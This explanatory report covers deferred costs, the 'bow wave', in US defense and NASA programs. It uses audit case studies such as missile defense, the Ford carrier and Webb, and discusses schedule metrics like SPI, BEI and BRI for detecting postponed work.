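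It is harder to say whether the wave has passed. In the 2021 plan, costs stay at the new level and rise slowly to $17.0 billion by 2025, which is more like a step than a wave. The next administration requested $15.5 billion for 2022. ExchangeMonitor's *Spending Deferrals on Civilian Nuclear Weapons Programs Headed Home to Roost* (2021) put that at 12 percent below the previous administration's estimate, but the estimate in GAO's table is $15.9 billion, which makes the difference about 2.5 percent. The request was also 37 percent above the $11.3 billion estimated for 2022 in NNSA's 2017 plan, the figure that had prompted the original warning. GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve Integration of Production Modernization Programs and Projects* (2024) noted problems with NNSA's schedules and cost estimates, so the agency's later totals may not be firm either.

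### A forecast for the whole Pentagon

NNSA's budget is small beside the Pentagon's. Todd Harrison, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, examined whether the Defense Department as a whole had a bow wave. In *Defense Modernization Plans Through the 2020s* (Harrison, 2016), he added up planned spending on 120 major weapons programs over 15 years. His main sources were the President's budget for 2016, the department's December 2014 reports on individual programs, the 30-year plans for ships and aircraft, and NNSA's long-range plan. He left out secret programs and the cost of operating the weapons.

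On these plans, spending would rise by 23 percent from 2015 to a peak in 2022. Air Force aircraft accounted for nearly half of the increase. Breaking Defense's *F-35A, LRSB, KC-46 Spark Spending Spike In 2020s* (2016) has Harrison's figures for each service:

- **Air Force:** aircraft purchases would go from $12 billion in 2015 to $22 billion in 2023.
- **Navy:** shipbuilding would go from about $17 billion to $23 billion in 2022, but aircraft purchases would fall from just under $16 billion in 2016 to about $10 billion around 2025.
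- **Army:** ground vehicles would more than triple, from just over $1 billion in 2015 to just over $3.5 billion in 2021, which Harrison called pocket change next to the Air Force's increase.

Defense Daily's *Next President Will Grapple With Defense Acquisition Bow Wave, Study Finds* pointed out that the peak was due a year after the end of the next five-year plan, where one would expect to find postponed costs. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Harrison worked from the 2016 budget, whose five-year plan ended in 2020, two years before the peak. He also used only one budget, so he couldn't show whether the peak was moving.

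Harrison offered four ways to lower the peak, without necessarily recommending any of them, and three were postponements. Delaying the replacement for the Minuteman missile by five years would save $2 billion a year in the peak years. The same delay would save $2.3 to $3.6 billion a year on the new bomber and $2 to $4.5 billion on the new missile submarine. The fourth option was to cut peak production of the F-35 fighter from 120 a year to 80, which would save about $4 billion. Harrison had a decent argument for delaying the missile, which was that the Air Force didn't need the replacement yet and its costs would then peak after those of the other programs. Such a delay doesn't create a bow wave if the later years have room for the cost.

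Within months, some of the planned costs had shrunk, some had moved and others had grown. Harrison listed changes in the 2017 budget, including a $3.5 billion slip in bomber funding over the five years, 45 fewer F-35s for the Air Force and 12 fewer small warships for the Navy. The budget also added 75 drones and more F-35s of the Navy and Marine Corps models.

To check whether the 2022 peak arrived, a researcher would have to add up the funding for the same 120 programs in the budgets Congress passed, and separate the programs that shrank from those that were delayed. The department's total weapons spending can't be used to check this, because it includes programs that started after Harrison's study.

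At least one large postponed cost was still ahead in 2026. The Minuteman replacement, now called Sentinel, began development in 2020, and the Air Force has been restructuring it since a cost breach it reported to Congress in January 2024. Oakley said estimated costs for 30 major programs had risen by $49.3 billion in a year, with Sentinel accounting for over $36 billion of the increase. So the program Harrison thought could most comfortably be postponed has become far more expensive, and most of its cost can't have come before his 2022 peak.

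The Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes budgets for Congress, also extends the Pentagon's plans beyond the five years. Like Harrison, it estimates what the plans would cost to carry out, not what Congress will spend.

### Worn-out equipment or postponed costs?

A spending peak can occur without any postponement. When a government builds many submarines, bombers and missiles in the same years, they tend to need replacing at about the same time. Many of NNSA's facilities date from the 1940s and 1950s. A planner in 1960 could have predicted an expensive decade or two in the early twenty-first century without assuming that anyone would postpone work.

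This explanation is reasonable, but it predicts a different pattern from postponement. If aging equipment causes the peak, the peak should fall in fixed calendar years. A submarine hull that will be unsafe in 2031 will be unsafe then regardless of the budget, so each new plan should show the peak one year nearer. If officials are pushing costs out of the budgeted years, the peak should stay about the same distance away. In NNSA's plans for 2014 through 2017, the peak stayed just past year five.

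NNSA officials had another explanation for the shortage of money, which was that Congress had capped spending through 2021. The caps can explain the shortage, but not why the jump kept moving. The 2017 plan's jump in 2022 fits this explanation, because that was the first year without caps. But the three earlier plans put their jumps in 2019, 2020 and 2021, when the caps would still be in force.

The two causes can also be hard to separate because postponement makes equipment older. When people suggested delaying the new missile submarine, the Navy replied that it had already extended the life of the old ones and pushed back the replacement as far as it could. If so, the hulls were wearing out, and the cost came due in the 2020s partly because the Navy had already postponed it. In Harrison's account of how these waves form, the overall defense budget falls, the services delay or stretch their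 programs, and everyone assumes "that funding will become available to cover these deferred costs" (quoted by the Niskanen Center).

Projections like Harrison's also assume that the services will carry out every plan, which they won't. Harrison lists 18 major programs that were canceled during development between 2001 and 2010, after the department had already spent $59 billion on them. Each cancellation removed future costs from a forecast, but some of those costs remained because the services often start another program to meet the same need. After stopping work on four of its six frigates in 2025, the Navy planned a different frigate, its third attempt at a small surface warship.

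Harrison's projection also leaves out cost overruns, which biases it in the opposite direction, toward understating costs. He cites a study by RAND, a research organization that often works for the Pentagon, that found costs grew by 46 percent on average. Another study he cites, by the Institute for Defense Analyses, found that cost growth was correlated with starting programs while budgets were falling. This fits Spinney's argument, since officials with little money have more reason to make a new program look cheap. But the correlation could also arise because tight budgets force programs to stretch out, which raises costs even when the first estimate was honest.

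We can't tell whether cancellations or overruns had the larger effect on Harrison's total. At NNSA, the costs clearly ran higher than forecast.

People who warn about a bow wave may be asking for money. The $5.2 billion figure for NNSA's unmet needs came from a letter in which the Energy Secretary asked OMB for that amount. An OMB official told GAO that most of the programs in the letter needed more analysis and justification, though later budgets suggest that the Secretary's figure was, if anything, too low. The Navy's warnings were easier to answer. It talked about the rising cost of ships without mentioning that it would soon be buying fewer aircraft, and some in Congress wanted to pay for the missile submarines outside the Navy's budget altogether. Harrison replied that the Navy could move money from aircraft to ships and didn't need a larger budget.

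## What happened when programs moved work past a milestone?

Budget totals can show a cost moving from one year to the next, but at NNSA they couldn't separate work that officials had put off from work they had underestimated. Auditors of a single program can sometimes tell the two apart, because they can trace a particular radar or elevator from the period when the program promised it to the period when the program paid for it. Such records exist for US missile defense, the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford and the James Webb Space Telescope.

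### Missile defense: from one block to the next

The Missile Defense Agency (MDA) develops interceptors, radars and satellites to protect the United States and its allies from ballistic missiles. In the 2000s it worked in two-year blocks. Block 2004 ended in December 2005, and Block 2006 covered 2006 and 2007. MDA told Congress what it planned to field in each block and what the block would cost.

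The Missile Defense Agency's cost figure for Block 2006 fell from $20.46 billion in March 2005 to $20.34 billion a year later, but only because the agency had moved $1.13 billion of future development costs for THAAD, a ground-based interceptor system, into Block 2008. Without those costs, the original goal would have been $19.32 billion, so the work that stayed in the block had become about $1 billion more expensive, according to GAO's *Missile Defense Acquisition Strategy Generates Results but Delivers Less* (2007).

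MDA had a decent reason for the move, since THAAD wouldn't be ready for use until a later block. GAO itself recommended that a block include only systems that would be at least partly fielded during it. But MDA applied the principle selectively. It left about $2.5 billion in the revised goal for an airborne laser and a pair of tracking satellites, which weren't going to be in service by the end of 2007 either. GAO says MDA moved the THAAD money to keep costs within the goal.

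MDA also lowered its delivery goals three months into the block. GAO's *Progress Made in Fielding Missile Defense* (2008) gives the original goals, the revised ones and what the agency had fielded by the end:

| | Goal, March 2005 | Goal, March 2006 | Fielded by end of 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-based interceptors | up to 15 | up to 12 | 14 |
| Ship-launched SM-3 missiles | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| Destroyers upgraded to intercept missiles | 8 | 7 | 7 |
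| Command-and-control suites | 3 | none (3 web browsers instead) | 1, plus 8 web browsers |
| Thule early warning radar | partial upgrade | deferred to Block 2008 | deferred |

MDA met or exceeded nearly all of its revised goals but missed most of its original ones. Both comparisons use the same deliveries, so a reader's opinion of the block would depend on which set of goals she had seen.

Some of these changes were sensible. MDA found that web browsers combined with planning laptops could do the job of a command-and-control suite for less money, so the suite didn't have to be delivered later. The Defense Department thought one full upgrade of the Thule radar would be cheaper than a partial upgrade followed by a full one. Three of the ship-launched missiles were late because MDA had to deliver three to Japan.

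The ground-based interceptors come closest to a bow wave. MDA had planned to field 18 by the end of Block 2004 but fielded 10. It moved the other eight into Block 2006, which already had seven planned, so that block's work more than doubled. By the end of 2006 the contractor had installed only four more. It then added a manufacturing shift and installed ten during 2007, bringing the total to 24, one short of the 25 MDA had originally promised for the two blocks. The agency cleared almost all of the backlog within two years, which shows that postponed work doesn't always keep accumulating.

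We don't know what MDA's postponed work cost. To cover technical problems in Block 2004, the agency used money that Congress had provided for other Block 2004 work. It then did that other work in Block 2006 and counted it as a Block 2006 cost, without recording the amounts. The reported cost is therefore too low for Block 2004 and too high for Block 2006, and nobody can correct the figures. MDA also postponed some Block 2006 work. When satellite testing went over budget in 2007, the program couldn't afford to launch the satellites that year and put off the launch until 2008.

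Contractors for seven missile defense systems went over their fiscal 2005 budgets by about $458 million, according to GAO's *Missile Defense Agency Fields Initial Capability but Falls Short of Original Goals* (2006). The next year, contractors working on Block 2006 systems overran by about $478 million, and officials told GAO that they would probably defer more work to stay within the block's funding.

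Earned value reports were less useful than they should have been because contractors had planned so much of the work as "level of effort," a category for tasks such as supervision that have no definite product. A level-of-effort task earns credit as time passes, so it can never be behind schedule. Government cost experts told GAO that a contract with more than 20 percent of its work in this category deserves investigation. Ten of the 11 pieces of contract work GAO listed exceeded that threshold. The highest, at 73 percent, was for developing, testing and delivering 12 missiles, even though missiles are a definite product.

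The airborne laser's report for fiscal 2007 was misleading for another reason. The contractor finished the year $3.7 million under budget and ahead of schedule, but only because the program had reset most of the contract's baseline in May, adding about $253 million and more than a year. The cumulative figures, which included work from before the reset, still showed an overrun of $74 million. The contractor overran its budget by more than $57 million in the 12 months to January 2007, but MDA rated its cost and program management "very good" for that period and paid it 88 percent of the available fee in those areas.

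MDA could change its goals without outside approval of a new baseline because missile defense hadn't formally entered the Pentagon's usual acquisition cycle. GAO acknowledged that this freedom had helped MDA field equipment faster. In December 2007 MDA's director approved a new kind of block, under which MDA would no longer defer work from one block to another. The agency had not yet estimated the total cost of any of the new blocks.

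### The Gerald R. Ford: finishing the ship after delivery

In a law passed for fiscal 2007, Congress capped the Navy's cost of buying the Gerald R. Ford, the first of a new class of aircraft carrier, at $10.5 billion. By the end of 2013 the cap had risen to $12.9 billion. A year later the ship was about 80 percent complete and further overruns looked likely, according to GAO's *Ford-Class Aircraft Carrier* (2014). The Navy decided to leave some of the work until after delivery and keep the money it freed as a reserve for problems in the remaining construction. It planned to request money for the postponed work later, through a separate budget account.

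The law allowed this because the 2007 act let the Navy adjust the cap for several kinds of cost, including outfitting and post-delivery costs, without asking Congress. Ships do need work after delivery, when the crew and aircraft come aboard and the Navy tests the combat systems. But the provision also meant that postponing a job until after delivery could keep its cost from counting against the cap. If the Navy postponed a $100 million job and spent the freed money on an overrun, the reported cost would stay the same, but the ship would be less complete and the government would still have to pay $100 million for the job.

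By the official estimate alone, the ship's cost in 2014 was $12.9 billion, which was within its $12.9 billion cap. GAO suggested that Congress count all the work in the original estimate against the cap, whenever the Navy did it. The Department of Defense disagreed. The practice was more than an emergency measure for a first ship in trouble. Navy officials regarded it as a way of managing the cap and planned to use it on the next ship, the John F. Kennedy. That ship was still in early construction, but the Navy had already decided to install some systems after delivery and to put off combat-system upgrades, worth an estimated $200 million to $250 million, until well after the ship was in service.

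The Ford was due in March 2016 and arrived on May 31, 2017. In October 2019 the Navy was still working to finish, test and certify the ship's 11 weapons elevators, which carry bombs and missiles and use electromagnetic fields instead of cables, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Ford (CVN-78) Class Aircraft Carrier Program* (2019). In May 2018 the Navy reported that it had breached the cost cap and raised it by $120 million, including $90 million for elevator work after delivery, according to GAO. The ship reached initial operational capability in December 2021, and the elevators were one reason its first deployment was late.

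The $90 million paid for work done after the milestone, but we can't tell how much of it was due to postponement, because nobody knows what the same elevator work would have cost before delivery. The technology was also new and difficult, so the elevators might have been late even if the Navy had tried to finish everything on time. The Congressional Research Service records another $1.39 billion that the ship received between 2014 and 2018 to help cover cost growth, which came from difficult construction and an optimistic first estimate as well as from any postponed work.

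### James Webb: keeping to each year's budget

The best-known estimate of what postponing work costs comes from NASA's James Webb Space Telescope. In June 2010, after years of delays and rising costs, Senator Barbara Mikulski asked NASA for an outside review. The Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (2010), led by John Casani of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found that the engineering was going well and that the problems were in budgeting and management.

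The project's managers planned enough work each year to use every available dollar and kept little in reserve. When something cost more than expected, they stayed within the annual budget by moving lower-priority work into a later year. The panel considered this acceptable, though not ideal, while engineers were still developing the telescope's new technologies, because nobody could yet estimate the total cost reliably. But the managers kept postponing work after July 2008, when NASA committed to a total cost of nearly $5 billion and a launch in June 2014. The managers' superiors knew this and tacitly accepted it.

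The panel said postponed work typically cost two to three times as much, because the delay made other tasks less efficient. If one team postpones a cable, for example, the people testing the instrument it connects to have to wait, or test without it and repeat the test later. The panel worked for about ten weeks, mainly from existing data and interviews, and didn't have time to make its own full estimate of the cost to finish. Its estimate of two to three times is probably best taken as the judgment of experienced engineers who had looked closely at one project.

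The multiplier can't have applied to everything the managers postponed. Suppose a project has planned work for every dollar of a $400 million annual budget, and its managers postpone $20 million of it. If the delay doubles the price, that work takes $40 million from the next year's budget, so the managers must postpone that much of the year's other work, which then takes $80 million from the year after. Five years after the first decision, the bill would be $640 million, more than the whole annual budget. Webb's managers didn't face anything like this. NASA and Congress kept adding money, and some of the lower-priority work presumably didn't delay anyone else.

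The increase also had causes other than postponement. The panel thought the telescope would cost about $6.5 billion, roughly $1.5 billion more than NASA had planned. To cause all of that increase, the managers would have needed to postpone $1.5 billion of work at a multiplier of two, or $750 million at a multiplier of three. The panel attributed much of the increase to the 2008 budget, which wasn't based on an up-to-date estimate of the individual tasks and left out work that had already come up during development but had no funding.

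NASA also put too much of Webb's reserve in later years. Goddard Space Flight Center, which ran the project, expects a development project to hold 25 percent in reserve every year, but Webb had less than 20 percent in 2009 and 2010, its two most expensive years. Managers with a problem in 2009 couldn't spend 2012 money on it, but they could move the work to 2012.

Webb's reports showed problems, unlike the missile defense and carrier figures. The project rated its own cost status "red" in seven of the nine quarters after the 2008 commitment. NASA's leaders concluded from the ratings that the contractor was failing to control its costs. They didn't realize that the estimate itself was wrong, partly because nobody at headquarters could independently estimate the cost of the remaining work. They gave the project more money a year at a time, which kept it going but didn't fix the plan.

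The panel put the earliest possible launch in September 2015, provided the project got about $250 million extra in each of the next two years. NASA agreed with the recommendations and began a new plan with adequate reserves in every year. According to the House Science Committee, NASA approved that plan in September 2011, with a total cost of $8.8 billion and a launch in October 2018. The cost was $2 billion above the top of the panel's range, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the panel had priced the earliest launch it thought possible.

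### Newer weapons programs

The same thing can happen on the Pentagon's fast-track "middle tier" route, which is for weapons that developers can prototype or field within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) reviewed seven programs that had taken this route with immature technology. When the fast-track effort ended, none of the seven was ready for production or fielding, and much of the development work remained. Some current programs plan to deliver an initial capability only years after their fast-track period ends. An official who checks that a program has kept to the five-year limit may not notice how much work is left for afterward.

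The Air Force's new training jet, the T-7, reached a conventional milestone with much of its testing still to do. The service decided in April 2026 to begin production, but most of the developmental testing won't be finished until April 2028, and tests of lower-priority requirements will run until May 2029. These dates come from GAO's 2026 assessment, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. GAO attributes the delays largely to extra engineering analysis, longer software development, and a shortage of flyable aircraft caused by missing spare parts and maintenance staffing problems. Starting production before testing ends will get the Air Force its trainers sooner if the later tests go well, but if they expose a fault, it will have to repair the jets it has already built, at a cost that won't be known for a couple of years.

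The Air Force cut the planned flight tests of a hypersonic cruise missile from seven to five, and officials say there is almost no slack left in the schedule. The Air Force may have narrowed the milestone and put off learning what the two missing flights would have shown, or five flights may be enough.

Reported averages can also understate delays. Major programs now expect to take more than 12 years, on average, to deliver a capability. Breaking Defense reports that GAO thinks this figure may be optimistic because several of the programs have run late without setting a new delivery date.

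### When the budget is late

Managers chose most of the postponements described so far, but a late budget forces them to postpone work. If Congress hasn't passed the year's appropriations by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running. These laws generally forbid agencies to start new programs, and they forbid the Pentagon to raise production rates. The Pentagon has worked under them in all but 4 of the last 49 fiscal years, according to GAO's *Effects of Continuing Resolutions on Selected Activities and Programs* (2026). From 2011 to 2025 they averaged about four months a year.

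The Marine Corps reported that continuing resolutions added $17.7 million to the cost of its Amphibious Combat Vehicle from fiscal 2022 through 2024. The program placed its orders later in the year than planned, and exchange rates had changed by then. This increase is a poor guide to what delay usually costs, because the same delay would have saved money if the rates had moved the other way.

Delay also affected how the Marines bought the vehicles. To keep production going, the program split its annual purchase into several smaller orders, which officials said could mean losing quantity discounts. In fiscal 2024, the limit on production rates kept the program from placing its full order. When the final budget arrived in late March, the program received money intended for other programs and completed the order before an April deadline, avoiding a price increase.

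Two examples from Joint Base San Antonio, in Texas, are closer to a direct comparison of prices. A contractor quoted about $400,000 to replace some heating and air-conditioning equipment. After a delay under a continuing resolution, the new quote was more than $78,000 higher, or about 20 percent. For another facilities contract, officials had an estimate of $579,000 before the delay and a quote of $1,445,000 after it, two and a half times as much. The second increase is in the range the Webb panel gave for postponed work, but some of it may be because the first estimate was too low.

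These forced delays make it easier to separate the effect of waiting from the difficulty of the work. When managers choose what to postpone, they may choose the work that is going badly, so a large bill later may reflect difficult work as much as the delay. Under a continuing resolution, work waits mainly because the money or the legal authority hasn't arrived. An air conditioner is no harder to install in June than in November, so the extra 20 percent more plausibly comes from the delay.

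GAO also compared fiscal years from 2013 to 2023 that had more than three months of continuing resolutions with those that had three months or less, leaving out two unusual years. By the middle of the years with longer delays, officials had committed about 31 percent of research and development money, compared with 41 percent in the other years. For procurement, the figures were 24 and 34 percent. In the years with longer delays, officials committed over 9 percent of each kind of money in September, more than in any other month. Contracting offices were left with more to spend at the end of the year, when they had little time to do it. This is like a small bow wave, although the end of the fiscal year limits how long officials can defer spending.

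The effects varied more among individual programs. Of the 74 weapons programs GAO surveyed, 36 reported effects on their schedules and 33 reported little or no effect of any kind. The survey doesn't represent all programs. For its detailed examples, GAO chose activities because they were likely to be affected, and it relied largely on officials' accounts. Officials who want their budgets on time have some reason to blame continuing resolutions for costs that also had other causes.

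### How auditors find their cases

The audits show that some officials have moved work past a milestone and then reported that they had met it or were on course to meet it. In a few places, the audits also give the cost of the later work. They don't show how common the practice is, because auditors mostly examine programs that are already in trouble. A Senate committee asked GAO to review the Ford after the agency had reported a $2.3 billion increase in construction costs, and Mikulski asked for the Webb panel because the telescope's delays and costs kept growing.

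Auditing only troubled programs can mislead even if every finding is correct. Suppose 40 programs postpone their hard work and 60 don't, and a quarter of each group gets into serious trouble. Auditors who examine only the 25 troubled programs find postponed work in 10 of them and show convincingly how it led to late and expensive repairs. Those 10 reports could all be accurate, even though the programs that postponed work were no more likely to get into trouble than the others. To discover that, the auditors would also have to examine the 75 programs that went well, including the 30 that postponed hard work and finished it without much difficulty.

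GAO chooses programs for its annual weapons assessment by cost and stage of development, and the 2025 edition covers 106 of the most expensive. The assessment is therefore a better guide to how often programs run late than a collection of scandals. To estimate how often postponement causes the lateness, GAO would need to record which jobs each program moved past each milestone, and what those jobs cost compared with similar jobs that other programs did on time. It would also need to follow the programs that recovered. The Missile Defense Agency's interceptors are a rare example of recovery, and GAO recorded how they caught up because Congress had ordered it to assess the agency every year.

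## Can schedule data reveal a bow wave early?

Auditors usually reach a program after it has run into trouble, but its managers get an updated schedule every month. The schedule lists a baseline finish date and a current forecast for each task, so an analyst can count the tasks whose forecasts keep moving before anyone reports a problem. With these counts, the analyst can detect some bow waves months before they show up in SPI or CPI, but will miss others completely, including those that planners build into the schedule at the start.

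### Why SPI always ends at 1.00

Every finished program has an SPI of exactly 1.00, so SPI can't show whether it finished late. The budget of the work planned to date reaches its total at the planned finish date and stays there, and earned value reaches the same total when the work is done.

Take a program with a budget of 100 and a plan of ten equal months, whose team works throughout at 80 percent of the planned pace:

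| Month | Planned to date | Earned | SPI | Time-based SPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 100 | 88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 100 | 96 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 12.5 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The team finishes two and a half months late without speeding up, but SPI rises from 0.80 to 1.00 during those months. Many real plans have less work in the last few months than in the middle, so SPI can start rising before the planned finish date. NDIA considers SPI ineffective over the last third of a project.

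The last column comes from earned schedule, a method that uses the same data but measures delay in time. An analyst finds how long the program should have taken under the baseline to reach its present earned value, and divides that by the time that has actually passed. By month 11 the team has earned 88, which it was scheduled to reach after 8.8 months, so the result is 8.8 ÷ 11 = 0.80.

In *Show Me the (Schedule) Metrics*, Cassidy and Chau (2025) recommend the method to analysts whose manager trusts a delivery date because SPI is close to 1. In their example, a 13-month project has done eight months' worth of work after ten months. The baseline leaves three months for the remaining work, but at the pace so far it would take more than six, and the project would finish about 16 months after it began.

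*A Comparison of Earned Value Management and Earned Schedule as Schedule Predictors* (Crumrine, 2013) tested both methods on what it describes as 64 major defense programs. Earned schedule was more accurate and gave earlier warnings. Many of the 64 are successive contracts for the same aircraft, including ten for the B-1B bomber's avionics, so the sample is less varied than 64 separate programs would be.

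Earned schedule removes SPI's drift at the end of a project. But like SPI, it is calculated from total earned value, so easy work done early still offsets hard work running late.

### Counting finished tasks

The baseline execution index (BEI) divides the number of tasks a program has finished by the number due by now in the baseline. NDIA considers it more objective than SPI, since a task has either finished or not, whereas somebody has to judge how much a half-finished task has earned. BEI also leaves out level-of-effort work, which is never late. If half the budget planned to date is for such work and the team has done 80 percent of the rest, SPI is 0.90, but BEI is about 0.80 if the tasks are similar in size.

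The current execution index (CEI) measures how closely finished work matches the latest forecast instead of the baseline. An analyst saves a copy of the forecast at the start of the month, then counts how many of the tasks forecast to finish that month did. In NDIA's example, the team forecast 37 finishes and completed 29 of those tasks, so CEI is 29 ÷ 37 = 0.78. Other tasks it finished that month don't count. NDIA wants CEI to stay above 0.80 and warns that a lower figure means work is slipping and possibly adding to a bow wave, though it gives no data to support the cutoff.

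Analysts can also compare past and forecast completions on a schedule rate chart, which plots running totals of tasks planned in the baseline, tasks finished, and tasks forecast to finish. NDIA advises analysts to investigate a sharp rise near the current date, which may be a bow wave.

Suppose a program has 1,000 tasks to finish in 40 months. After 24 months, 600 tasks have come due and the team has finished 480, so BEI is 480 ÷ 600 = 0.80. That leaves 520 tasks, but the baseline allowed for only 400 in the last 16 months, so the to-complete index is 520 ÷ 400 = 1.30. The team has averaged 20 tasks a month and needs 32.5 to finish on time. If its best month so far was 27, the forecast requires the team to average a pace it has never reached for the remaining 16 months.

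The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, uses this to-complete index. NRO's *Predictive Analytics* (2022) includes a card of thresholds that marks a forecast as optimistic when the index is above 1.10. The card also subtracts the to-complete index from BEI and marks any result below −0.05 as unfavorable. The example program's result is 0.80 − 1.30 = −0.50. Another slide in the same presentation treats a positive difference as risky, which makes sense only if the analyst subtracts BEI from the to-complete index. That order gives +0.50, so both slides flag this forecast. An analyst who applied the other slide's rule to the card's formula would wrongly pass it.

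The to-complete index can mislead if the program changes its finish date, because the formula contains no dates. If managers extend the schedule by ten months, the team has 26 months for 520 tasks and can keep working at 20 a month, but the index is still 1.30. The index is therefore useful mainly when managers insist on the original date. In that case, it stays informative after BEI has become almost useless. With 950 tasks due and 900 finished, BEI is 0.95, which looks comfortable, but 100 tasks remain instead of the 50 in the baseline, so the to-complete index is 2.00. NDIA says BEI isn't very accurate once a program is more than about 85 percent complete.

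### Did the team finish the tasks that were due?

BEI doesn't depend on which tasks a team finishes. Suppose the baseline calls for ten tasks this month, four easy and six hard. The team finishes the four easy ones, postpones the hard ones, and finishes six easy tasks that were due next month. It has finished ten tasks when ten were due, so BEI for the month is 1.00. If it forecast those ten tasks at the start of the month, CEI is also 1.00. A team can postpone the same hard work every month and keep a perfect CEI, as long as it includes each postponement in its forecast.

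The baseline realism index (BRI) is designed to catch this. It counts only the tasks that were both due and finished this month, which here gives 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. Of the indexes analysts commonly calculate from a schedule, BRI is the closest to a direct test for easy-first work.

It also penalizes teams that are early. A team that finished every task a month ahead of its baseline date would have a BRI of zero, because no task finished in the month it was due. A companion measure, the baseline progress index (BPI), counts tasks finished in *or before* that month and would give the same team 1.00. But on NRO's card a program is "way off plan" if *either* index is low enough, so after six months the early team would be in the worst category. An analyst would soon realize what had happened, but a dashboard that just colors programs red or green would need somebody to check it.

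### NRO's evidence

NRO's most striking example is a program that was heading for the kind of formal reset that adds budget or time. These are some of its cumulative figures:

| | SPI | CPI |
|---|---|---|
| October | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| December | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| March | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| June | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| September | 0.97 | 0.87 |

SPI stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 all year and showed no schedule delay. NRO reads the June CPI as the first warning of cost trouble and the September CPI as clearly unfavorable. According to NRO, BRI had already shown schedule problems in December, six months before the June warning and nine months before the September figure.

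On another program, senior leaders asked the contractor and the government program office for one slide each on the program's status. The contractor described the program as meeting its schedule targets, with an SPI of 0.99 and a CPI of 1.12. The program office's slide showed a steep fall in BRI. Both slides could be accurate, for the reason given in the ten-task example.

These cases show that BRI can reveal trouble early, but not how often it does, because an office that recommends an index will naturally present cases in which it worked. NRO (2017) promoted baseline realism as an early indicator, illustrated with invented data, well before the office had a study to support the claim.

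NRO sponsored the study as a capstone project at the Naval Postgraduate School in the 2020–21 academic year. NRO's leaders had come to think that its schedule analysis relied on anecdotes and professional judgment. The researchers took unclassified data from the Naval Air Systems Command, which buys the Navy's aircraft, and compared schedule measures with what later happened to milestones and earned value, looking for cutoffs that would predict serious delays.

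The card NRO built from the study includes the following categories. BRI and BPI are six-month averages, and "late" means more than 30 days after the baseline date.

| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| On plan | BRI at least 0.65, and under 32 percent of finished tasks were late |
| Monitor closely | BRI 0.65 or less |
| Behind and trending worse | BRI below 0.80, with a six-month trend of −0.05 or worse |
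| Way off plan | BRI 0.20 or less, *or* BPI 0.35 or less |
| Overwhelmed by late tasks | at least 80 percent of finished tasks were late |

The last category is probably the most useful for finding a bow wave that has already formed. A team in that position spends nearly all its time on old work, and the tasks due now are slipping into next month.

NRO uses "unfavorable" to mean that a program is likely to have a major milestone delay or a restructuring within 6 to 12 months, but it doesn't say how likely. Its slides don't report how many programs the researchers studied, how many delays the thresholds missed, or how many healthy programs they flagged. Those numbers matter to a manager deciding whether to act on a warning. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are heading for a major delay. If the index flags 16 of them and 24 of the 80 healthy programs, it catches most of the delays, but only 16 of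 its 40 warnings are right.

NRO claims to have "proved predictive capability with completed programs." That would be a strong test if the researchers set the cutoffs using some programs and tested them on others. If they used the same programs for both, the cutoffs would look more accurate than they would be on new programs. NRO's first listed plan for future work was to add more programs to the data, which suggests that it didn't regard the cutoffs as final.

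The cutoffs seem unsettled. In *Advanced Earned Value Management*, Peters, Hodgins and Levin (2024) cite NRO's 2021 material and put "on plan" at a BRI of 0.80, not 0.65. They work at a Johns Hopkins laboratory that collaborates with NRO. Under the 2022 card alone, a program with a BRI of 0.70, few late tasks and a falling trend is both "on plan" and "behind and trending worse." NRO also measures the share of forecast finishes that happen on time, much as CEI does, and classifies a six-month average of 0.67 as "smooth sailing." NDIA's example team, at 0.78, would miss NDIA's target but comfortably pass NRO's.

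GAO is more cautious about numerical cutoffs. Its *Standard Quantitative Measurements for Assessing Schedule Health* sets no pass-or-fail thresholds for the measures GAO uses to check whether a schedule is well built, and it gives the severity of an error more weight than the number of errors. The same approach suits a search for postponed work, because one neglected task can matter more than fifty late ones.

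Peters and colleagues also compare the indexes on a single program. BPI falls into the "way off plan" range in month 22, and they forecast that BRI will do so in month 35. SPI dips briefly below 0.80 and recovers. They conclude that the newer measures would give managers more time to respond. But the data are invented, so the warnings can't be checked against a real outcome, although Peters and colleagues say the general results resemble what they have seen on several actual programs. The two newer indexes also reach the "way off plan" range more than a year apart, so the timing of the warning depends heavily on which one a manager watches.

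### Can a good early CPI rule out a bow wave?

In 1993 David Christensen and Scott Heise reported that cumulative CPI in a sample of 155 defense contracts generally moved by no more than about 0.10 once a contract was 20 percent complete. If CPI were this stable in other programs, managers could learn most of what they need from early cost figures and wouldn't have to count tasks. The finding became a popular rule of thumb, but later researchers, among them Kym Henderson and Ofer Zwikael, questioned whether it applies more widely, because CPI settled down only late in many of the projects they examined. NDIA still expects future cost efficiency to be similar to past CPI.

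Even where the rule holds, a sizable bow wave is possible. A $1 billion contract with a CPI of 1.00 at 20 percent complete could end at 0.90 without breaking the rule. The final cost would then be about $1.11 billion, and the whole $111 million overrun would come from the later work.

The easy-first program described earlier would break the rule, since its CPI was 1.00 at 40 percent complete and 0.77 at the end. The rule fits most contracts, but it is poor evidence about a program whose remaining work is unlike its finished work. In NRO's example, CPI fell by 0.12 in eleven months, but we can't count that for or against the rule without knowing how complete the program was in October.

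A bad CPI is more informative than a good one. Cassidy and Chau describe a task that is 81 percent complete, with a healthy-looking SPI of 0.97 but a CPI of 0.33. The team has stayed almost on schedule by spending three times the budget for the work it has done. A program can hold back a schedule bow wave this way as long as the extra funding continues.

### Bow waves the counts miss

A bow wave can form without any task slipping if planners schedule the hard work late from the start. Suppose the library had always planned its record transfer for phase four. The team could have finished every task on its baseline date for nine months, with BEI, CEI and BRI all at 1.00, and still had five months of work left for the last three. These indexes measure how far a team has departed from its plan, so they would not have shown that the plan itself was bad.

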